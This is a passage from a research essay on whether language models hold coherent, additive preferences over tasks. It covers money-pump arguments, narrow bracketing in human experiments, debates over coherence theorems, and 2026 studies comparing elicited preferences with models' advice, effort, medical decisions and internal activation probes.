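| Result | Has nothing and is down 0.5 | Has A, worth 2, for 1.8 |

The chooser that judges each deal alone gives up 3.6 and gets back 3.1, even though it never makes a deal that looks bad and has the same values as the chooser that comes out ahead.

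A chooser can lose just as much from the opposite departure from additivity, when tasks are worth more together than separately. Suppose A and B are worth 1 each but 3 together, because one task makes the other more interesting. A chooser that has both and judges each deal alone will sell A for 1.1 and B for 1.1, then buy the pair back for 2.9. It has both tasks again but has lost 0.7. If it considered its total holdings, it would refuse to sell A for 1.1, because they would be worth 2 less without A.

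In both examples, the value of the pair differs from the sum of the separate values by 1. That difference is the most a seller can take in one round, and the seller gives part of it back to make each deal attractive. If the values add, the seller can take nothing, and the chooser can safely judge each deal alone. So additivity is useful to a chooser that doesn't keep track of its other choices, but unnecessary for one that does.

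The remedy is also simpler than for a cycle, because this chooser only has to remember what it already has. A chooser with a cycle has to change its preferences or act against them.

Work on consumer choice confirms that avoiding a money pump doesn't require additive values. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) counts a shopper's purchases as a money pump if the shopper could have bought the same bundles for less by matching them differently to the prices. For example, someone who buys one poem when poems cost 1 each and two when they cost 3 each spends 7 in all, but buying two at the low price and one at the high price would have cost 5. The paper describes a known result that purchases are free of such pumps exactly when they maximize U(x) − p·x, the value of the bundle minus its price, for some continuous, strictly increasing and concave function U. A concave function allows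 each extra unit to be worth less than the one before. A shopper who values one poem at 2 and a pair at 3, for instance, will buy two when the price per poem is below 1 and one when it is between 1 and 2, and so can't be pumped in this way.

Language models often answer each question in a new conversation, with no record of their other choices unless the developer supplies one. They then have to judge each deal alone, however carefully they reason. Suppose Haiku valued the filter guide at 2.0 credits, the creature task at 1.5 and the pair at −0.5. It could lose 4 credits a round, the difference between the sum of the separate values and the value of the pair. These values are invented, because Gambee's ratings measure how often a model picks an option, not what it would pay for it.

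### Narrow bracketing in people

Economists call this habit narrow bracketing. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, define a narrow bracketer as someone who applies the same preferences separately to each set of options, while a broad bracketer applies them to all the possible combinations. They repeated an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had published in 1981, in which people make two choices on the same sheet of paper:

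- A, a sure gain of £2.40, or B, a 25% chance to gain £10
- C, a sure loss of £7.50, or D, a 75% chance to lose £10

Many people avoid risk when they stand to gain and take risks when they stand to lose, so they pick A and D. Together, these give a 25% chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75% chance of losing £7.60. B and C together give a 25% chance of gaining £2.50 and a 75% chance of losing £7.50. Choosing B and C therefore amounts to choosing A and D with an extra 10p, whatever happens.

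With real money at stake, 28% of 53 participants chose A and D. When Rabin and Weizsäcker showed another 45 participants the four combinations with the amounts added up, none chose that combination. In a US survey with larger, hypothetical sums, adding up the amounts reduced the share from 66% to 6%. Hardly anyone chose the combination when the amounts were added up, so the people who chose A and D did not want what they got. As with Hsee's dinnerware, the presentation determined whether people noticed that one option was plainly better.

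Bracketing doesn't explain every such mistake. For another pair of gambles in the survey, 29% of respondents still chose the inferior combination when they saw the gambles combined, and Rabin and Weizsäcker admit they have no good explanation.

They also proved that any narrow bracketer can end up with an inferior combination whenever its caution about a gamble changes as the same amount is added to all the payoffs. Suppose someone values an even chance of £10 or nothing at £4, and an even chance of losing £10 or nothing at −£5. This person will take a sure £4.10 over the first gamble, and will take the second gamble over a sure loss of £5.10. Together, these choices give a gain of £4.10 or a loss of £5.90. The opposite choices would have given a gain of £4.90 or a loss of £5.10, which is 80p better in either case.

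Narrow bracketing is safe only for people whose caution never changes in this way, a pattern called constant absolute risk aversion. For them, the cash value of two unrelated gambles together is the sum of their separate cash values. So, as with A and B, people can decide on each gamble separately without loss if the values add. Rabin and Weizsäcker show that even a chooser who gives almost all the weight to its total winnings, and very little to each gamble alone, can end up with an inferior combination.

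### From wasted pennies to utility functions

Yudkowsky uses pumps like these to argue that if an agent such as an AI isn't visibly wasting things it wants, an observer can describe it as having consistent utilities and probabilities. In his example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with. No single exchange rate between apples and oranges is consistent with all her trades.

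Using a consistent exchange rate requires much less than having additive values. Alice could value her first orange at five apples and her third at two, and she would still do best by applying one exchange rate to every trade if the trades were small and she knew all the offers in advance. The right rate would depend on how much fruit she ended up with. Yudkowsky notes that the rule applies less neatly when some options are too large for the budget.

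Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about chance. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with every chance of winning halved, so these preferences violate the independence axiom. In his pump, a coin toss decides whether a person gets nothing or plays the first choice, with a switch initially set to the sure million. Before the toss, the person pays a penny to move the switch to the 90% chance. If they get to play, they pay another penny to move it back.

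Someone with foresight wouldn't pay the first penny, but Gustafsson again has a version in which foresight doesn't prevent the loss. Suppose the switch starts at the 90% chance and the person can move it after the toss. They know they would then move it to the sure million. Before the toss, they prefer the switch to stay where it is, so they pay to lock it, although they could have left it alone for free.

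Yudkowsky says the examples in his essay aren't proofs and that the real argument is the complete class theorem. He also accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. But he says people might be unable to spot a much more capable machine's mistakes, so it would still look consistent to them.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objects that this description fits anything. The research group AI Impacts (2021) explains in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks that exact history highest. An agent that pays three credits to get its filter guide back may have wanted to make three swaps. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) compares this with someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't pumped its customer, who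 wanted to spend time in Paris. Grace accepts that any behavior is compatible with maximizing expected utility, but she argues that coherence arguments still imply a pressure toward goal-directed behavior.

Shah's objection is correct if the observer may describe outcomes in any way that makes the behavior look sensible. Gustafsson sees the same problem. If a chooser could treat "the filter guide" and "the filter guide when I could have had the poem" as different outcomes whenever it liked, no choices would be inconsistent. He therefore treats two outcomes as the same if a rational chooser would have to be indifferent between them. The argument then depends on a judgment about which differences are worth caring about, and that judgment can't be derived from the mathematics.

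The judgment is easier to check in an experiment than in theory. After a model has paid three credits to go around the circuit, the experimenter can offer it a choice between the filter guide with ten credits and a series of three swaps that ends with the filter guide and seven credits. A model that prefers swapping for its own sake will choose the swaps, and one that was pumped will choose the ten credits. Before the test, however, the experimenter has to decide what counts as an outcome, because almost any pattern can look deliberate afterward.

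### Agents with gaps in their preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes a different part of the argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He argues that the theorems cited for Yudkowsky's conclusion don't establish that an agent is open to exploitation unless it maximizes expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about exploitation. The complete class theorem is about avoiding inferior strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments are meant to supply the missing step, but they rely on assumptions that may be false.

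Thornley focuses on completeness. An agent may have no preference between two options without being indifferent, which he calls a preferential gap. Improving one option slightly can help distinguish a gap from indifference. If a model is indifferent between the poem and the creature task, adding one credit to the poem should make it prefer the poem. If it has a gap, it may still have no preference between the two, even though it prefers the poem with a credit to the poem without one.

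Such a model can lose a credit. It starts with the poem and a credit, swaps them for the creature task, and then swaps the creature task for the poem alone. Neither swap goes against its preferences, yet it prefers what it started with to what it ends up with. Unlike the pump for cycles, this one doesn't force the model to lose, because it could also have declined either swap.

Thornley proposes a rule that removes the risk by having an agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The model could still accept the creature task, but it would then refuse to swap it for the poem alone. Thornley shows that an agent with foresight can follow this rule without ever acting against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive. Such an agent can therefore keep its gaps without being exploited, even though an agent with gaps doesn't maximize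 expected utility.

Gustafsson has a longer series of offers that forces an agent with preferential gaps to pay, but it assumes that the agent ignores the options it turned down earlier. He considers a policy much like Thornley's and sees nothing irrational in departing from it, because the reason for adopting it disappears once the better option is no longer available. He may be right about rationality, but that doesn't show that a capable AI would depart from the policy. The policy protects the agent without making it worse off, so developers would have reason to build it in. Thornley therefore has the stronger argument about what advanced AI will be like.

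The rule requires the agent to remember what it has turned down. A language model that starts each conversation with no record of the others can't follow the rule across conversations, just as it can't take account of its total holdings.

One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* replies that Thornley attacks too narrow a definition, and that Yudkowsky claims only that an agent that avoids a particular kind of self-defeating behavior has a corresponding kind of consistency. That is a fair reading of Yudkowsky's essay, and the money pump for cyclic preferences is an example of this claim. But a collection of such results doesn't establish that an advanced AI will have a single utility function, because an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid the losses without having one.

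Cyclic preferences remain a problem however this dispute is settled. Gustafsson argues against cycles without assuming completeness, and Thornley assumes there are no cycles when he proves that his rule never conflicts with an agent's preferences. So a chooser may leave some tasks unranked without losing anything, but it needs some other protection if its preferences are cyclic.

Gaps may also be easier to find in existing data than they seem, because the pattern of a model's forced choices can be informative. For example, a model might pick the poem with a credit over the poem alone 95% of the time, but split evenly between the creature task and either version of the poem. A gap would explain why adding the credit doesn't change how often the model picks the poem over the creature task. This pattern also violates strong stochastic transitivity, so some of the violations that Chawla and colleagues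 found in every model they tested could be signs of gaps instead of errors or multiple rankings. However, their experiment didn't include the small improvements that would show this.

### Offering the trades to a language model

No well-known experiment has taken a language model through a full cycle of paid swaps. The closest is in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024). The experimenters describe a problem with a clear objective and several kinds of resource, and for every pair of resources they ask a model which unit it would rather have. They then ask whether it would change its preferences to remove a particular cycle. The experiment measures how many cycles there are and how many of them the model rejects. The experimenters chose cycles because cycles make very simple money pumps possible, but the procedure they describe includes no trades, so a model that says it would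 remove a cycle might still accept the swaps.

*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes a test in which a model's choices can lose it money without a series of trades. The model reads that a country has two currencies of exactly equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and that people tend to favor one of them, for example by preferring 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. It then chooses between a sure amount and a lottery with an even chance of 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. Both outcomes of the lottery have the same value, and the sure amounts are worth 100%, 80% or 50% of it. A model that takes 5 Tenits because it favors Tenits therefore gives up half the money. This is closer to the example of Alice's fruit than to a cycle, because the loss comes from valuing equal things unequally.

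A direct test would need few resources, and the main difficulty is finding a fee that matters to the model. In Gustafsson's argument, the fee can be anything that makes an option worse in a way the chooser cares about, so the experimenter could attach a dull chore to each swap, such as copying out a price list. The experimenter would first need to check that the model prefers each task without the chore, because the task and the chore form a sequence, and a model that judges sequences by their average or their best task might not respond to the chore as expected.

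The experimenter could then offer the circuit in both directions, with the swap listed first in half the trials, and let the model carry out the task it ends up with. A separate test for narrow bracketing could offer the model two similar poems one at a time, within a single conversation in one version and in separate conversations with no shared record in the other. If the model buys both poems only when the conversations are separate, it can take account of its total holdings when it knows what they are. If it buys both in both versions and then sells the pair at a loss, the missing record isn't the only cause of the loss.

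## Whether elicited preferences predict what models do

A money pump works only on a chooser that acts on its preferences. A language model could rank tasks without cycles and value every sequence at the sum of its tasks' values, yet the ranking might affect only its answers to questions about preference. Across several studies from 2026, such answers predicted a model's advice well but the quality of its work poorly.

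### Offering a preferred outcome as a prize

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, using the method of Mazeika and colleagues. The choices were between outcomes in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and political policies. They fitted each model and domain separately, and the utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4% and a minimum of 88.9%. The choices also passed checks for transitivity. Within one religion, nationality or species, saving more lives almost always had a higher utility.

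Each model then entered a writing contest. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if judges picked the model's text as the best. The model wrote two texts for the same assignment, one with a prize from the top third of its ranking and one with a prize from the bottom third. Three other models compared the texts without seeing the prizes.

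Such a test can fail because the model has no room to improve. Zhou and Ackerman therefore chose open-ended writing tasks, where one draft can be better than another: essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. They also compared prompts with and without a plea to do the best possible work, to check that the models could vary their effort and that the judges would notice.

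| First version | Second version | First version judged better | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred prize | Dispreferred prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for effort | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful prize | No prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
| Preferred prize | Prize for a children's hospital, no plea | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

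The plea improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and assignment, while the preferred prize did so in none. In the last row, a preferred prize gave no improvement over the hospital version, but the plea easily improved it, so the models could have written better. The models did not ignore the prizes entirely, since they wrote worse for harmful causes. But developers probably train models to oppose those causes, so the worse writing may be a mild form of refusal.

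The preferred prizes could still have a small effect. The percentages leave out ties, which made up more than half of the 8,400 comparisons between preferred and dispreferred prizes. When Zhou and Ackerman divided the decided comparisons into tenths by the gap in utility, the share for the preferred prize was highest, at 57.3%, in the tenth with the largest gaps. With about 390 comparisons in each tenth, that is nearly three standard errors above chance. But it is the highest of ten figures, and there was no significant upward trend across all the gaps (p = 0.59). A larger test using only the most and least preferred outcomes could settle this.

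Letting the models reason first made no difference on the essays. Offering a preferred prize showed no benefit on programming problems either, where the models solved 57.7% with a preferred prize, 59.5% with a dispreferred one and 57.3% with none.

The models may not have believed in the sponsor. A commenter on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the study, conceded that it is hard to put human lives at stake in an essay contest while keeping it realistic. The reply was that a more pointed prompt risks telling the models what the experimenters want. But disbelief would not validate the fitted utilities, because the questions used to fit them were just as hypothetical, and a model that doubts the sponsor has no better reason to think that answering "A" will save pandas.

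Gambee's ratings of sequences come from the same kind of choice, in which the model gives up nothing. Even if the ratings had added up perfectly, they would not show that a model works harder on a sequence it rates highly. The prize results don't transfer directly, because they concern outcomes in the world, while Gambee's options were tasks for the model. An experimenter could connect the two by offering tasks as prizes, so that a good grant abstract earns the model the poem, or the poem and then the filter guide. But effort alone would be a poor test of additivity, because if no prize changed the model's effort, every effect would be zero and the effects would still add up.

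### Advice, refusals and accuracy

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Katarina Slama and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared several kinds of behavior in the same five models. They asked each model for its preference between every pair of 72 possible donation recipients, then had it rank 36 of them directly. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. In separate conversations, the models then advised users about donations and answered questions on their behalf.

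The models' advice closely matched their own preferences. When a user asked which of two recipients to support, ratings derived from the model's advice correlated with its preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When a user wanted to divide $100,000, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The models also refused more often to advise on recipients they preferred less. The models were not told to act on their preferences, but the prompt for the paired questions described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged them to. Choosing a recipient for a user is also very similar to choosing one for oneself, so a high correlation is less surprising here than for a different kind of behavior.

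To test accuracy, the researchers had models answer yes-or-no questions about short passages from the BoolQ benchmark. They told the models that the user was in a competition and would donate any winnings to a named recipient. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, one tended to be less accurate for them, and two showed no significant relationship. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect in two models would count as weak evidence of a general pattern.

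The correlations in the two positive cases, 0.55 and 0.64, make the effect look larger than it was. For the model with the higher correlation, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. A correlation across 72 recipients can be high even when accuracy rises very little, as long as it rises steadily.

The researchers found no effect of preference in any model on longer tasks that required web searches, programming or finding security flaws. But they used only ten recipients, with five attempts per task for each, and acknowledge that they could have missed small effects. They also suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress the influence of preferences on their work. If so, preferences might have more influence in a model with weaker helpfulness training.

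When a model disliked both recipients in a pair, the experimenters had to retry the question after refusals more often than the sum of the two separate effects would predict. This apparent failure of additivity may result from measuring refusals by the number of retries. If a model refuses each attempt with probability p, the average number of refusals before it answers is p/(1 − p), which is also the odds of refusing. Suppose the odds are 1 for two neutral recipients and each disliked recipient triples them. One disliked recipient leads to 3 refusals on average and two lead to 9, but adding the separate effects predicts only 5. On the log-odds scale, which Bradley–Terry ratings use, the effects add exactly. Anyone using refusals to test additivity over task sequences would therefore have to choose the scale first.

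The advice results suggest that sequence ratings could predict which of two plans a model would recommend to a user, but they give little reason to expect that the model would carry out the higher-rated plan better.

### Preferences inferred from medical decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, inferred preferences from decisions instead of asking for them directly. Given a patient's details, a model could diagnose an illness, diagnose no illness, or defer the decision. In a separate prompt, it estimated the probability p that the patient had the illness. If a false alarm has a cost of c_FP, a missed illness c_FN and a deferral c_defer, the expected costs are

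diagnose illness: (1 − p) × c_FP

diagnose no illness: p × c_FN

defer: c_defer

Suppose the three costs are 1, 5 and 0.5. A model that minimizes expected cost will diagnose no illness if p is below 10%, diagnose illness if p is above 50%, and defer in between. Yamin and colleagues used an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula to three options to find the relative costs that made a model's actual decisions most probable. They then calculated how often the model chose the action with the lowest expected cost. The decisions were still answers to described cases and affected no patients.

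The experimenters tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning on four medical problems. The table shows how often each model's decisions matched three sets of costs: those inferred from its decisions, those it stated when asked, and those inferred when the prompt included its own probability estimate.

| Model | Inferred costs | Stated costs | Inferred costs, with probability in the prompt |
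|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 85.0% |

GPT-5 with minimal reasoning followed its stated costs less than a third of the time, which is worse than picking among the three actions at random. The inferred costs have an advantage in this comparison because Yamin and colleagues fitted and scored them on the same decisions, but a gap of 58 percentage points is too large to attribute to fitting two cost ratios.

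A high score for inferred costs doesn't always mean that a model is weighing costs against each other. On some problems, the models nearly always deferred, and a model that always defers would score 100% with a deferral cost of zero.

Putting the probability in the prompt made the models more consistent, but they also deferred less, as if deferring had become more costly relative to a wrong diagnosis. Telling a model which costs to use had mixed success. For GPT-5, the inferred cost ratios moved away from the requested ones in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

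Asking a model to put a number on each task and each sequence would be a poor test of additivity. The model can do arithmetic, so it can give numbers that add up without making choices that fit them. Showing it the single-task ratings before it chooses between sequences would have a similar drawback, because the prompt might create the additivity that the experiment was supposed to detect.

Keeping the questions in separate conversations would also help. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026) found that some of the agreement between models' self-descriptions and their behavior seems to depend on both being in the same conversation, where the model can read its earlier answers. Giving models a persona made their self-descriptions more stable across conversations but no better at predicting behavior.

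Even preferences inferred from choices can differ between settings. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when answering questions designed to measure preferences than when playing strategic games. Similarly, a model's choices between isolated task sequences might not predict how it orders its work when another agent's actions affect the result.

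### Allowing a model not to choose

Forced choices create another problem, because they produce an apparent preference even when a model has none. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when models can give neutral answers. Mahajan and colleagues asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in the abstract. The models also chose between two actions in 3,000 described dilemmas, with different values supporting each action. The paper calls the dilemma choices "revealed", although the models never had to act on them.

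When models had to choose an option in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the match between a model's two rankings varied widely. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "it depends" to the abstract questions but still had to choose in the dilemmas. Mahajan and colleagues left these neutral answers out of the rankings, which removed comparisons where the model had only a weak preference or none.

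When the models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many of them. This drop isn't evidence that their actions contradicted their values, because many models gave neutral answers so often that too few choices remained for a reliable ranking. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time. In the abstract comparisons, the 24 models gave neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

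Putting a model's own abstract ranking into its instructions before showing it the dilemmas improved the match for a few models and worsened it for many, including all the Claude models. A model may therefore not apply its ranking even when the ranking is in its instructions.

In a sequence test, how the experimenter handles neutral answers could change the ratings a great deal. Suppose a model compares two sequences 100 times. It chooses sequence A 20 times and sequence B 5 times, and has no preference in the other 75 comparisons. If the experimenter drops the neutral answers, A wins 80% of the time and the Bradley–Terry gap is 1.39. If the experimenter splits them evenly, A wins 57.5% of the time and the gap is 0.30. If neutral answers are more common for sequences than for single tasks, this decision could make additive preferences look non-additive, or hide a departure from additivity.

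Gambee's two response formats gave ratings of different sizes, and they also differed in whether the model could decline. A better test would record different kinds of neutral answer separately. "I would rather do neither" ranks both options below doing nothing. "I like them equally" suggests that their ratings are close. "I can't compare them" may indicate a preferential gap, which no single rating can represent.

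### A direction that tracks task preferences

Researchers can also look for preferences inside a model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the score is higher the further the activations lie along that direction.

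*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg and colleagues, May 2026) reports such a direction for task choices in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. An earlier report, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, describes the method for Gemma. Gilg gave Gemma pairs of tasks drawn from a pool of 10,000, which included real user requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests, and Gemma had to do the task it chose. Gilg fitted a utility to each task from these choices, then trained a probe to predict that utility from Gemma's activations when the model read the task alone.

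On new tasks, the probe's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the utilities and predicted the model's choice between two tasks 77% of the time. But a probe can achieve this without detecting how much the model favors a task. Gemma likes mathematics, so a probe that only detected mathematics problems would give high scores to many of Gemma's favorite tasks. Gilg calls information about what kind of task it is descriptive, and information about how much the model favors it evaluative.

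Leaving a whole topic out of training can separate them. A probe that had learned only to recognize favored topics should do badly on a topic it had never seen. When Gilg left out each of twelve topics in turn, the correlation fell only slightly, to 0.82. With activations from a version of Gemma that had not yet been trained as an assistant, it was 0.63. A formula that used a general numerical summary of the task's text instead of Gemma's activations reached 0.35.

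A stronger test changes the preference and keeps the task the same. Gilg told Gemma that it loved or hated a subject such as cheese, then gave it tasks about that subject. A probe that detects only a task's content should give a cheese task the same score in both cases, but one that detects how Gemma values the task should change its score. On tasks about the named subjects, changes in the probe's score correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often Gemma chose the task. The probe's scores also reflected conflicting instructions, such as loving cheese and hating mathematics, on mathematics problems about cheese.

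This is good evidence that the probe detects more than a task's topic. It doesn't show that Gemma itself values cheese, because the model could be representing what the character in its instructions would choose. Gilg discusses the related possibility that any agency belongs to the characters a model plays rather than to the model.

The predictions of a probe trained on Gemma's default preferences correlated with persona preferences at 0.74 for a practical Midwesterner, 0.73 for a devotee of beauty, 0.38 for a villain and −0.16 for a sadist, whose favorite tasks were harmful requests. The probe may therefore partly detect features such as harmlessness, which usually make a task acceptable to the assistant but don't predict the preferences of a persona that enjoys harm.

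A probe trained on the villain's preferences did much better on the sadist's, with a correlation of 0.68, so the personas seem to share part of a representation. Training on several personas also improved predictions for others, even when the total number of tasks was fixed. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports a similar limitation for traits such as assertiveness, which models encode differently under different personas. A probe trained on the standard assistant may therefore work less well in other settings.

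To test whether the direction affects choices, Gilg altered Gemma's activations along it while the model read each pair of tasks, raising one task's score and lowering the other's. This had a modest effect, changing the chance of choosing a task by about 17%, and only for pairs where Gemma didn't already have a strong preference. Random directions had almost no effect.

An experimenter could use the same probe to score sequences without asking the model to choose. The scores wouldn't automatically be additive, because the activations for a prompt with two tasks are not the sum of the activations for each task alone. But Gilg trained the probe on single tasks, so the experimenter would first have to check that it predicts real choices between sequences. They would also need to measure the probe's score for doing nothing and repeat the test under several personas, since values could be additive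 for the assistant but not for another character.

Altering the activations could test more directly whether values add. If they do, increasing the value of the filter guide should shift the log-odds of choosing every sequence that contains it by the same amount. If the filter guide matters less when it accompanies a harmful task, the shift should be smaller for those sequences. The alteration would have to affect only the filter guide's part of the prompt, and the experimenter would need to check that it changed the filter guide's value equally in each sequence.

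## What inconsistency means for attributing goals and values

Gemma 3 27B's favorite tasks were harmful requests when its instructions described a sadist, but not when it answered as an ordinary assistant. Ratings therefore don't show whose goals they reflect, or whether they reflect goals at all. Researchers and philosophers have proposed several answers, which differ on how much a failure of additivity or transitivity would matter.

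### Values that a utility function describes

Mazeika and colleagues interpret their fitted utilities as values that a model really has. Their best argument is that the utilities also predicted comparisons not used in the fit, roughly predicted choices between lotteries, and matched a pattern in the internal activity of larger Llama models. These results would be surprising if the utilities came only from the question format.

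On this account, a failure of additivity doesn't weaken the claim that the model has values, because a utility function can assign any number to a sequence. But adding up the utilities of individual tasks no longer reliably gives the utility of a sequence, so each sequence may need its own rating.

A cycle is a more serious problem than a failure of additivity, since no utility function fits it. But one cycle in a hundred triples doesn't refute a function that predicts most of the other choices. A defender can call the function an approximation and ask where it goes wrong. A more basic objection, for which Ajayi and colleagues cite the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs, is that such fits are too easy to find. A good fit may only summarize the choices the model happened to make.

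### The choices of a character

In 2023, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds described language models as role-players. Ajayi and colleagues summarize this position as the view that a model is a superposition of billions of possible characters and has no single stable identity.

Later work gives training a larger role. Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah proposed the persona selection model in 2026. As *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarizes it, a model first learns to simulate many humans, fictional characters and AIs, and further training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The experiment in *Story Imprinting* fits this idea. After a model was trained only on third-person stories about human characters, the Assistant picked up the characters' habits, such as talking about crows after a certain trigger.

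*R²A* (2026) expresses the idea as a formula, which in simplified form is

P(answer | prompt) = Σ q(z | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, z)

The sum runs over the possible personas z, and q is the chance that the prompt brings out persona z. This resembles Chawla and colleagues' mixture of rankings, except that here the shares depend on the prompt, which includes the two tasks being compared. Suppose a choice between the filter guide and the creature task brings out a practical persona, which picks the filter guide. The creature task and the poem bring out a naturalist, which picks the creature task. The poem and the filter guide bring out a literary persona, which picks the poem. Each persona has a consistent ranking, but the choices form a cycle every time. The probabilities of these three choices sum to 3, whereas with fixed shares they could not sum to more than 2.

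A preference cycle of any strength is compatible with the persona account. But the account can't be tested as it stands, because any pattern of choices could be explained by some set of personas. An experimenter can make it testable by fixing the persona in the prompt. If switching between personas causes the cycle, fixing the persona should make the cycle disappear.

The default persona seems fairly steady, at least in Gemma. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* measured the model's utilities for 200 tasks both without a persona prompt and with one saying it was a helpful assistant, and the two sets of utilities had a correlation of 0.975. Another prompt in the paper described a character that would rather do ten easy tasks than one hard one, so a persona can also include preferences about bundles of tasks. Additivity could therefore hold for one persona and fail for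 another.

A result from Ajayi and colleagues seems to show that assistant training creates coherence, but their scoring method may account for much of the difference. Only 10.1% of preference curves never fell for a version of GLM-4.5 without assistant training, compared with 79.5% for the trained version without reasoning. They scored the untrained version by its exact probabilities, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure, while the trained version's answers at a temperature of zero would have hidden many such dips. The closest curve that never changes direction fitted both versions about equally well, explaining 96.4% of the variation for the untrained version and 95.7% for the trained one.

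Wang and colleagues think tedium aversion conflicts with the persona of a helpful assistant. This objection is weaker if the Assistant also absorbs traits from human characters.

If the persona account is right, an inconsistency comes from a character or from switching between characters. Such an inconsistency is a reason not to infer "the model wants to write poems" from "the Assistant prefers the poem." But that inference would be doubtful even if the choices were perfectly consistent, since a good actor can play a consistent character.

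### More than one chooser

Chawla and colleagues call a model with several rankings a "parliament of thoughts." They have a plausible reason to expect several rankings, since the training text comes from millions of authors with incompatible values and the people who rate a model's answers may also apply different standards. The researchers say only that models behave as if they had these rankings, and do not claim to have found a mechanism.

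On this account, a model with cyclic preferences still has coherent values, but it has several rankings rather than one. Each answer comes from a single ranking, so the average of all the rankings may not match any answer a user gets. Averages can also mislead researchers about whether two models agree. Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B had similar overall rankings in the moral dilemmas, although some of the separate rankings within them disagreed. A failure of additivity counts against the account only if it occurs within one ranking, because a mixture of additive rankings can look non-additive.

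In the formula that Chawla and colleagues fitted, the model draws one ranking for each answer, so "parliament", where members vote, doesn't quite describe it. The difference would show in the data. If a model held Condorcet's three rankings in equal shares and drew one each time, it would follow each step of the cycle in two-thirds of its answers. If it followed the majority of the rankings instead, it would follow each step every time.

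Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has independently confirmed the rankings and that correlated errors across items could look like several rankings. They suggest looking for the rankings in models' written reasoning or internal activity. Until someone finds them, a fit with three rankings describes the choices but doesn't establish that the model contains three agents.

### Goals as the best explanation of behavior

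Interpretationism is the theory that a system has beliefs and desires if its behavior can be suitably interpreted as rational in light of them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) attributes the theory to Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. For Dennett, a system is a believer in the full sense if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behavior well. Philosophers have begun to apply interpretationism to language models. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) consider cases where a model seems to refer to something new. These cases are hard to explain if models only pass on meaning from human text, and interpretationism offers a way to attribute intentions to the model itself.

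On this account, we can attribute goals and values to models with incoherent preferences for the same reason that we can attribute them to incoherent people. Many of the Harvard undergraduates who wanted a French dinner sooner rather than later also wanted it after a Greek one. They still liked French food, and knowing that would help a friend choose a restaurant for them. Similarly, when a model's preferences violate additivity or transitivity, we lose only the predictions that depend on the violated property.

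A model's beliefs can also explain some failures. On Robert Stalnaker's definition, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Suppose a model likes each of two tasks but prefers doing nothing to doing both. It may believe that it has room to finish only one and that half-finished work is worse than none. Its values could still be additive, and the experimenter could check by telling it that it has room to finish both.

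In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) find the evidence for beliefs and desires in language models suggestive but inconclusive. Coding agents break a goal into smaller ones, run tests and try again when a plan fails, and it is natural to describe this behavior in terms of beliefs and desires. But a user supplies the goal, the agent usually starts each session without memories, and training may have given it only shallow dispositions that change with the prompt.

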